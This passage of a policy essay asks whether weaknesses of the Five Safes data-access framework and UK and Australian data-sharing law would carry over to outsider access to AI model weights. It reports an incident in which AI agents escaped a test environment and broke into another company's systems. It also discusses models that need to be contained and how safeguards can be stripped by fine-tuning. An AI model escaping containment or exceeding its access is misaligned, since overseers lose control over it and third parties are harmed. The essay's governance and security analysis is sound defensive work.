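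Some critics of the bill saw the existing arrangements for statistics as a model. In a Commons committee debate (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Economy Bill (Tenth sitting) Debate*, 2016), one speaker praised the National Statistician's ethics committee, most of whose members came from outside government, and suggested copying it to protect data under the bill's other chapters.

In June 2018, MPs considering the research code raised concerns closer to the framework's weaknesses. In Hansard's official record of the debate, *Draft Research Code of Practice and Draft Accreditation Criteria* (2018), Labour's Liam Byrne called the six conditions "pretty high level" and asked how new ethical guidance would change the code. The minister, Margot James, said that the Authority would keep the code under review and that both Houses could scrutinise revisions. Byrne also worried that insurers might get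 health data, but the Act already excluded health bodies' data, which addressed much of that concern.

Another Labour MP, Mike Gapes, asked whether companies would profit from public data. James replied that only statisticians and accredited researchers with projects for the public good would have access, but accepted that such work might also produce a commercial return. Under the British criteria, a company's researcher can qualify if the main purpose of the research is to serve the public interest, whereas in Australia companies cannot become accredited users.

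Gapes also noticed that processors could keep identified records for "a limited time" and then apply for an extension, and asked whether they could extend it indefinitely. James did not answer. The final code requires a clear research reason and the data owner's consent for an extension, but does not limit the number of extensions.

### Later reviews

The ICO had promised parliament that it would review the sharing powers once they were in use. In *The ICO's review into data sharing under the Digital Economy Act 2017*, the ICO concluded that the Act provides a supportive framework with "robust safeguards". This conclusion covers data sharing under the Act in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the research conditions.

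Other reviewers were more concerned about data not being shared. In 2023, the Office for Statistics Regulation found good progress across government but also remaining barriers. It recommended, in a passage Humpherson quotes, that people who write data sharing agreements consider whether they need to restrict the data to one use. In her 2024 review of the UK Statistics Authority, Denise Lievesley took the view that the law enables data sharing, even though people cite it as a reason not to share.

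The text of the Act supports Lievesley's view. The Act overrides most other restrictions, and it requires accredited "research" but does not require this to be a single narrow project. The Authority could probably approve broader programmes of research, as Humpherson has suggested, by changing its criteria. The code already lets a processor reuse de-identified data for further accredited projects if the data owner agrees.

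The law is less flexible about the conditions themselves. The Five Safes framework can fairly be compared to a graphic equaliser, because each control can be turned up or down, but a custodian who adjusted the six conditions in section 64 this way would break the law.

### The 2026 revision

Parliament has barely changed the research chapter. The only change in 2025 updated a cross-reference to data protection law, and the draft *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* concern a section on energy suppliers. The accreditation criteria may change much more. The Authority set a consultation on new criteria to run from 31 July to 23 October 2026.

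Several of the proposals would replace loose expectations with minimum conditions. The UK Statistics Authority would require every researcher to complete training, whereas the 2018 criteria required only the training the Authority chose to impose. Researchers would have to be physically in the UK while using the data, and processors would have to detect attempts to hide a user's location. Processors would also have to report suspected breaches without undue delay and disclose past incidents, including those that led to no regulatory action.

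The proposals include some of what the Royal Statistical Society wanted in 2017. Processors' policies would have to cover a minimum list of topics and be online, where researchers and data owners could easily find them. The Authority would still judge whether a policy covered each topic "adequately".

Researchers would qualify more easily. Two years of applied research experience would be enough, instead of three years of quantitative research, and a degree could count if it included training in research methods, even without much mathematics. This would admit capable people whom the old rule kept out, such as social scientists who combine interviews with statistics. Some of them may know less about how a table can reveal a person's identity, so more would depend on the compulsory training and on the staff who check outputs.

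If the Authority is relying on those other controls to justify the easier entry, it is offsetting one dimension against another when it sets the minimum conditions, which custodians cannot do when they apply them. The Authority can also do this without a vote in parliament, because it only has to consult before it changes the criteria, although the Act gives both Houses a say over the code.

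## Whether the flaws would carry over to AI weight access

A law on access to AI models would face the same choice between fixed conditions and adjustable controls. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and let customers use the models through an online interface. Weight access means letting approved outsiders work with the weights under controls, without publishing them. As with microdata, researchers want detail that the owner is afraid to release.

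### Why outsiders want the weights

The need for weight access is greatest in interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published papers and interviewed twelve researchers. They found that interpretability work often involves reading and changing both the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it processes an input). "You'd need everything," one researcher told them. People who measure what a model can do mostly need only to send it many prompts and read the replies, though they would also like to fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples).

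Fine-tuning matters to auditors because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that fine-tuning can bring out such abilities and give a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

Some audits do not need access to a model's weights. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each network's size, its access to the audited model and the number of queries it could make. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive in catching a developer passing off a model's answer to one question as its answer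 to another. In detecting lies by large language models, the largest gain came from access to a single internal layer. The first two experiments audited small models built for the purpose, so the results may not hold for commercial ones.

In late 2026 most vetted outsiders get far less than the weights. Brundage and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party evaluators have "black-box" access, meaning they can query a model but not look inside it. The academic programmes listed in *After the Award* (2026) include a team subscription for scientists and several credit schemes that help researchers pay to use models or computers. OpenAI gives vetted cybersecurity researchers more permissive versions of its models, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services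 Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

OpenAI did not give outside researchers full access to its models even after a serious incident, in which its autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

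### Proposals that resemble the Five Safes

No one appears to have published a proposal to govern weight access with the Five Safes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a long study of access to AI systems, mentions the framework in only one sentence, which is about research data.

Secure research environments do apply the framework to AI models, but they do so to protect the patients in the training data. When a researcher trains a model on confidential health records inside such an environment, the model may reveal some of those records. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) therefore treats the model as an output and describes software that runs simulated attacks on it before release. These tests do not protect a valuable or dangerous model from theft.

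Other authors have proposed similar arrangements without using the framework. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the most capable models, or giving researchers a sandbox in which they cannot access the raw weights. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a proposal on an AI safety forum, would give auditors access to the weights in physically secure rooms like those governments use for classified papers. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* compares weight access for verified users to restricted medical databases, but warns that applying the principle to AI would require "careful new design".

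The nearest working example is a trial by the non-profit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined put a model and the Institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents neither side could read. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved. The test itself took under two hours. The trial was small and used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

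Hurel and colleagues come closest to covering all five dimensions. Their recommended controls include vetting evaluators, limiting access to a defined evaluation, using environments that allow no export, and agreeing how to disclose dangerous findings. None of these works tests whether the criticisms of the Five Safes apply to model weights, so any answer is an inference from their descriptions of the technology.

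### Offsetting when nobody can de-identify the file

Removing detail from records is the control that depends least on users' honesty, but model weights have no good equivalent. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that an owner of medical facts can disclose some and keep others private, whereas a model is more like a tool with many uses. There is "no sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

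Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its makers published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users couldn't use the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it fully. OpenAI limited GPT-2 differently in 2019 by releasing smaller versions first, but those versions were worse at harmless tasks too. A developer could also leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, but auditors would then be examining a different model from the one the public uses.

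The owner can still limit how much of the model a researcher sees. If one layer of activations is enough to study lying, the owner doesn't have to share all the weights. But for a project that must read and change all the weights, the data dimension gives almost no protection. Protection then depends on the controls on people, projects, settings and outputs, which Culnane and colleagues thought a single dishonest user could get around all at once.

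In February 2023, Meta relied on vetting when it released LLaMA, a new language model, to approved researchers. The full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Vetting the researchers could not make up for letting them keep copies. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

In the earlier invented example of a remote research environment, the chance of a leak per user was 0.1 per cent if failures were independent and 1.2 per cent if dishonest users looked for gaps. Suppose that the same figures apply to weight access and that each project has one user. If the chance of a leak from each project is *p*, the chance of at least one leak from *n* independent projects is

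P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Invented chance of a leak per project | 50 projects | 250 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent failures) | 5% | 22% |
| 1.2% (dishonest users seek gaps) | 45% | 95% |
| 2.4% (looser vetting as well) | 70% | Over 99% |

A regulator who approved each project separately might consider a 1.2 per cent risk of a leak acceptable every time and still face nearly even odds of a leak across 50 projects. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, the regulator would have to limit each project's risk to about 1 in 5,000.

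The total risk across everyone with access matters more for weights than for most data. If 50 researchers each leak a different extract of survey records, they do far more harm than one would, but a single leak of a complete copy of the weights exposes the whole model. RAND, an American research institute, says stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse them. The thief can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, run the model unmonitored and pass copies to others. Shevlane points out that an owner cannot revoke information once it has shared it. The harm may fade when equally capable models become freely available, but until then the owner cannot undo it.

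However, the invented figures may overstate the risk of theft. In the original example, dishonest users often succeeded because they could photograph records on a screen. Meta's published model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. If a thief took one photograph every second and each captured 5,000 weights, copying the model would take more than two and a half years without a break.

A secure environment can exploit this size by limiting the speed of outbound traffic. By Solaiman and colleagues' figures, the same model takes up about 405 gigabytes when compressed. A thief could send it out in about 11 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but would need 15 months at 10 kilobytes a second. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would cap outbound traffic from "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that hold the weights and run only authorised software. It would allow interpretability research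 and fine-tuning inside them.

Offsetting might therefore work better for weights than for records if the concern is one researcher smuggling out the file. It would work no better against misuse that doesn't require removing the file. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator who uses a version of the model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. A well-written project proposal would not stop this person, and neither would a slow connection, because the answers would be short enough to memorise or photograph.

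No one can yet replace the invented percentages with real ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different forms of access affect the risk of theft as an unanswered research question.

### Security levels that start with the attacker

Critics of the Five Safes complained that a custodian could answer all five questions without naming an attacker. The best-known framework for protecting weights, set out by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, makes that omission impossible because each of its five security levels is meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same title that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one.

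In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart says level 1 is enough against amateurs and level 3 addresses cybercrime syndicates or insiders. At level 5, the developer is a priority target for a nation state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines this top level as protection that could plausibly defeat the most important operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions.

RAND extended the approach in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, lists 44 ways to attack them and again sets five levels. It is built around the question of what an organisation would need to "secure insight X against an adversary with capability level Y". The Five Safes does not include the adversary's capability level.

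A regulator can test a claim about a RAND level, at least in principle. If a developer says that its environment meets level 3, the regulator can hire a team with the skills of a criminal syndicate and see whether it gets the weights. The test would be costly, and a team that failed might have been unlucky, but the test could show that the developer's claim was false. Nobody could run such a test on the organisation that called itself "Five Safes compliant".

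The levels do not determine how much protection a given model needs. RAND calls the newer framework descriptive, not prescriptive. It gives Y a clear meaning, but a developer or regulator still has to choose it, as with ε in differential privacy. The levels also do not help anyone decide whether a study is worth doing or whether its results are safe to publish, both of which the Five Safes covers.

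Hurel and colleagues fill part of the gap between the two. They name seven kinds of risk from outside access and suggest who might cause each. For example, states or competitors might steal a model, and criminals might obtain an evaluator's password. They also rate how much each form of access adds to each risk. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and querying it a medium one. Permission to change the internals carries a high risk of weaponisation, because a user could remove the safeguards or insert hidden behaviour.

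These ratings came from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from records of actual thefts, and the authors call them indicative. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project. But a regulator that disagrees with a rating can see which risk it refers to and dispute it, which a general score for "safe people" does not allow.

With weight access, the model itself can also be an attacker, a risk that survey data never posed. Hurel and colleagues mention models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, but concentrate on risks from human action. The Hugging Face breach shows why the risk from the model matters for a research environment. If researchers remove a model's safeguards and give it tools to test it, the environment has to contain the model as well as the researchers. A custodian could ask the usual five questions about a trustworthy team and a worthwhile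 project without considering whether the environment can contain the model.

### What would make an output or a project safe

Research on a model has no equivalent of the minimum cell count for statistical tables, partly because the results can pose two unrelated risks. They might help someone copy the model or misuse it.

The amount of data copied is only a rough guide to the danger. If a layer produces 10,000 activations for each word and each takes two bytes, the activations for a million words fill 20 gigabytes, which would take 23 days to leave through the 10-kilobyte-per-second connection. A cap that blocks theft would therefore also block some ordinary research data, and the team would have to do most of its analysis inside. Outputs small enough to fit under the cap can still reveal a lot. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out details of a model's design from the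 probabilities it assigns to possible next words. RAND warns that people can pass on some algorithmic insights in a brief conversation.

The size of an output does not indicate how dangerous its misuse could be. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may be one sentence long. An output checker would have to know whether the prompt works, whether it works on other models and whether the developer has had time to fix the problem. These are questions for security specialists, and the answers can change within weeks.

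Experience with ordinary research environments suggests that such checking is hard. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that the environments it studied had no mature process for checking trained models, and that a model is not safe just because the checker cannot "see" anything disclosive in it. Simulated attacks offer a better test. In an analogous test for AI weight access, specialists could try to use a team's findings, before publication, to rebuild part of the model or defeat its safeguards. This could reveal an unsafe output, but passing the test would show only that those specialists had not succeeded.

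A safe project is even harder to define. In data research, an assessor can usually tell a study of hospital waiting times from a search for a neighbour's records, at least on paper. In AI research, good and bad projects may involve the same steps. An auditor testing the worst a model can do may train away its refusals, but so may a criminal, and an assessor cannot tell from the proposal which of them wrote it.

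Bucknall and Trager recognise part of this difficulty. They propose giving more trusted researchers more sensitive access, but say that someone would have to decide who belongs in each tier, what counts as research and how to make those decisions fairly. Their rule that researchers should get only the minimum access they need is easier to check. An assessor can ask why a study needs the weights, and why queries, a fine-tuning service or a few layers of activations would not be enough. Experiments like those of Goyal and colleagues could provide evidence, though a poor result with limited access may only mean that nobody has yet found the best method.

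The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how the vagueness could carry over to AI. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, the same word that Australia's DAT Act uses for most of its data sharing principles. Charnock and colleagues say the code does not explain what this means in practice, and propose three levels of access to fill the gap. The code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That makes it easy to see that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, who had about a week, had less time than this.

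It is also unclear who could verify these judgements. The developer knows the model best, but it has more reason than an outside regulator to hide bad news, because an audit might embarrass it. The regulator may lack the skill to spot a dangerous output. The certificates in the OpenMined trial let both sides confirm which code ran, but somebody still has to decide whether that code and its results are safe.

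### Why the flaws might not carry over

Weight access would start with some advantages that data sharing lacked. Security engineers wrote about named attackers before any law on weight access existed, so legislators would not have to add a threat model to a framework developed without one. RAND says measures at the lower levels are close to industry practices that most leading developers may already follow. This is weaker evidence about the higher levels, and a plan to resist a state does not prove that a developer can do so.

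A legislator could also impose minimum conditions from the start, as Britain did for research data, rather than add them late, as Australia did. No existing scheme of weight access is large enough to prevent this. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current arrangements as fragmented and dependent on private companies, with no shared definition of access, risk or safeguards.

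The five questions may still be useful as a checklist, because the security levels don't cover purpose or publication. The table pairs each question with a possible condition. The conditions are inferred from the problems described above, though several of the controls appear in the RUSI report or the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

| Dimension | Question for weight access | A condition that an applicant could fail |
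|---|---|---|
| Projects | Why would less access not do? | A written reason, with evidence, for each form of access |
| People | Who will use the model, and who else could use their accounts? | Named and screened users, hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically |
| Settings | Which attacker must the environment withstand? | A stated security level, an outside test, no downloads and a cap on outbound data |
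| Data | Which model and which parts of it? | Read-only access unless the project has approval to make changes |
| Outputs | Could the results help someone copy or misuse the model? | Review by a specialist from outside the project before release |

Used this way, the Five Safes would organise the questions, and the conditions would provide the protection. An official could still fill in the form badly, but a missing test or an account with no expiry date would be easy to find.

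Researchers could also avoid weight access altogether. Shevlane suggests that they could send the developer a tool, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results. This removes the risk that a researcher will take a copy of the weights. One of the people Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought that researchers could map some of a model's inner structure without seeing the weights, but another said that even this would reveal a good deal about the design. Shevlane's approach also leaves the developer in charge of the test, so an auditor who suspects the developer of cheating would need something like the enclave's certificates.

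### Lessons for an access law

The clearest lesson is that a law should forbid anyone to download the weights of a model whose theft could do serious and lasting harm, however valuable the project or well regarded the researcher. *Beyond the Binary* would allow downloads by credentialed researchers, but the LLaMA leak suggests that credentials are not enough. A licence would not repair the damage either. *Beyond the Binary* itself cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

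The law should also require the regulator to specify the kind of attacker that each environment must withstand, and to limit the total risk from all projects. Nobody can calculate that total reliably, so the regulator might instead cap the number of people with deep access to a model at any one time. A cap is crude, but it stops many individually reasonable approvals from adding up unnoticed.

Within these limits, officials could balance one control against another. A team that needs only a few activations might work remotely, while a team that wants to rewrite the weights might have to work in a guarded room. The setting would depend on the depth of access, much as the British test for de-identified data depends partly on where researchers will use the data. The law should not let officials accept a less secure setting on the grounds that the research is important.

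Reassessment should follow events as well as the calendar. The obvious triggers are:

- a more capable version of the model, or new tools that let it act outside the environment
- a newly discovered attack, or a suspected breach
- a change in the research team or the purpose of the project
- the publication of an equally capable model, which may justify looser controls

A regulator can act on these only if the weights are still in an environment it can close. It may also have to plan far ahead. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* deals first with measures that take years to arrange, such as building work and hardware purchases. If a model needs a more secure environment before one is ready, the regulator will need the power to reduce or suspend access until it is.

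The right to refuse access needs different treatment for AI weights than it gets in data-sharing law. A statistical office that refuses a researcher is usually protecting other people's records, but an AI developer that refuses an auditor may be protecting the public from theft of the weights or itself from an unwelcome finding, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. Australian data custodians could refuse for any reason and agreed to very little sharing under the DAT Act, and AI companies would have at least as much reason to refuse.

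Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could decide which projects get access. A statute could go further and give the final decision to a body outside the company. The developer could still object on stated security grounds and propose a safer way to do the same study. Because a leak could harm people who have no part in the project, a public security agency should also be able to challenge an approval. The appeals proposed in Australia would not allow this.

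One test may not suit every applicant. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers who defend other systems. A government that wants to see a model before release raises different questions about purpose and power from a university team that wants to study its activations. Britain's separate chapters for research and public services are therefore a better template than Australia's single set of principles.

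Finally, lawmakers have to decide whether one body should both encourage access and police it. Shevlane imagines a central repository whose overseers would decide how outsiders may use each model and monitor compliance. Bucknall and Trager describe a trusted intermediary that might enforce safeguards and host joint research, though they warn that it could concentrate power in the leading companies. Combining the roles would make good use of scarce expertise, but after a leak, the same body would be investigating a project it had promoted and approved.

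Electronic Frontiers Australia raised this objection to the National Data Commissioner, and it is stronger for weights because a single mistake may be irreversible. The access body could still advise applicants and design environments. A separate investigator would test those environments without warning, look into breaches and be able to suspend a project at once.
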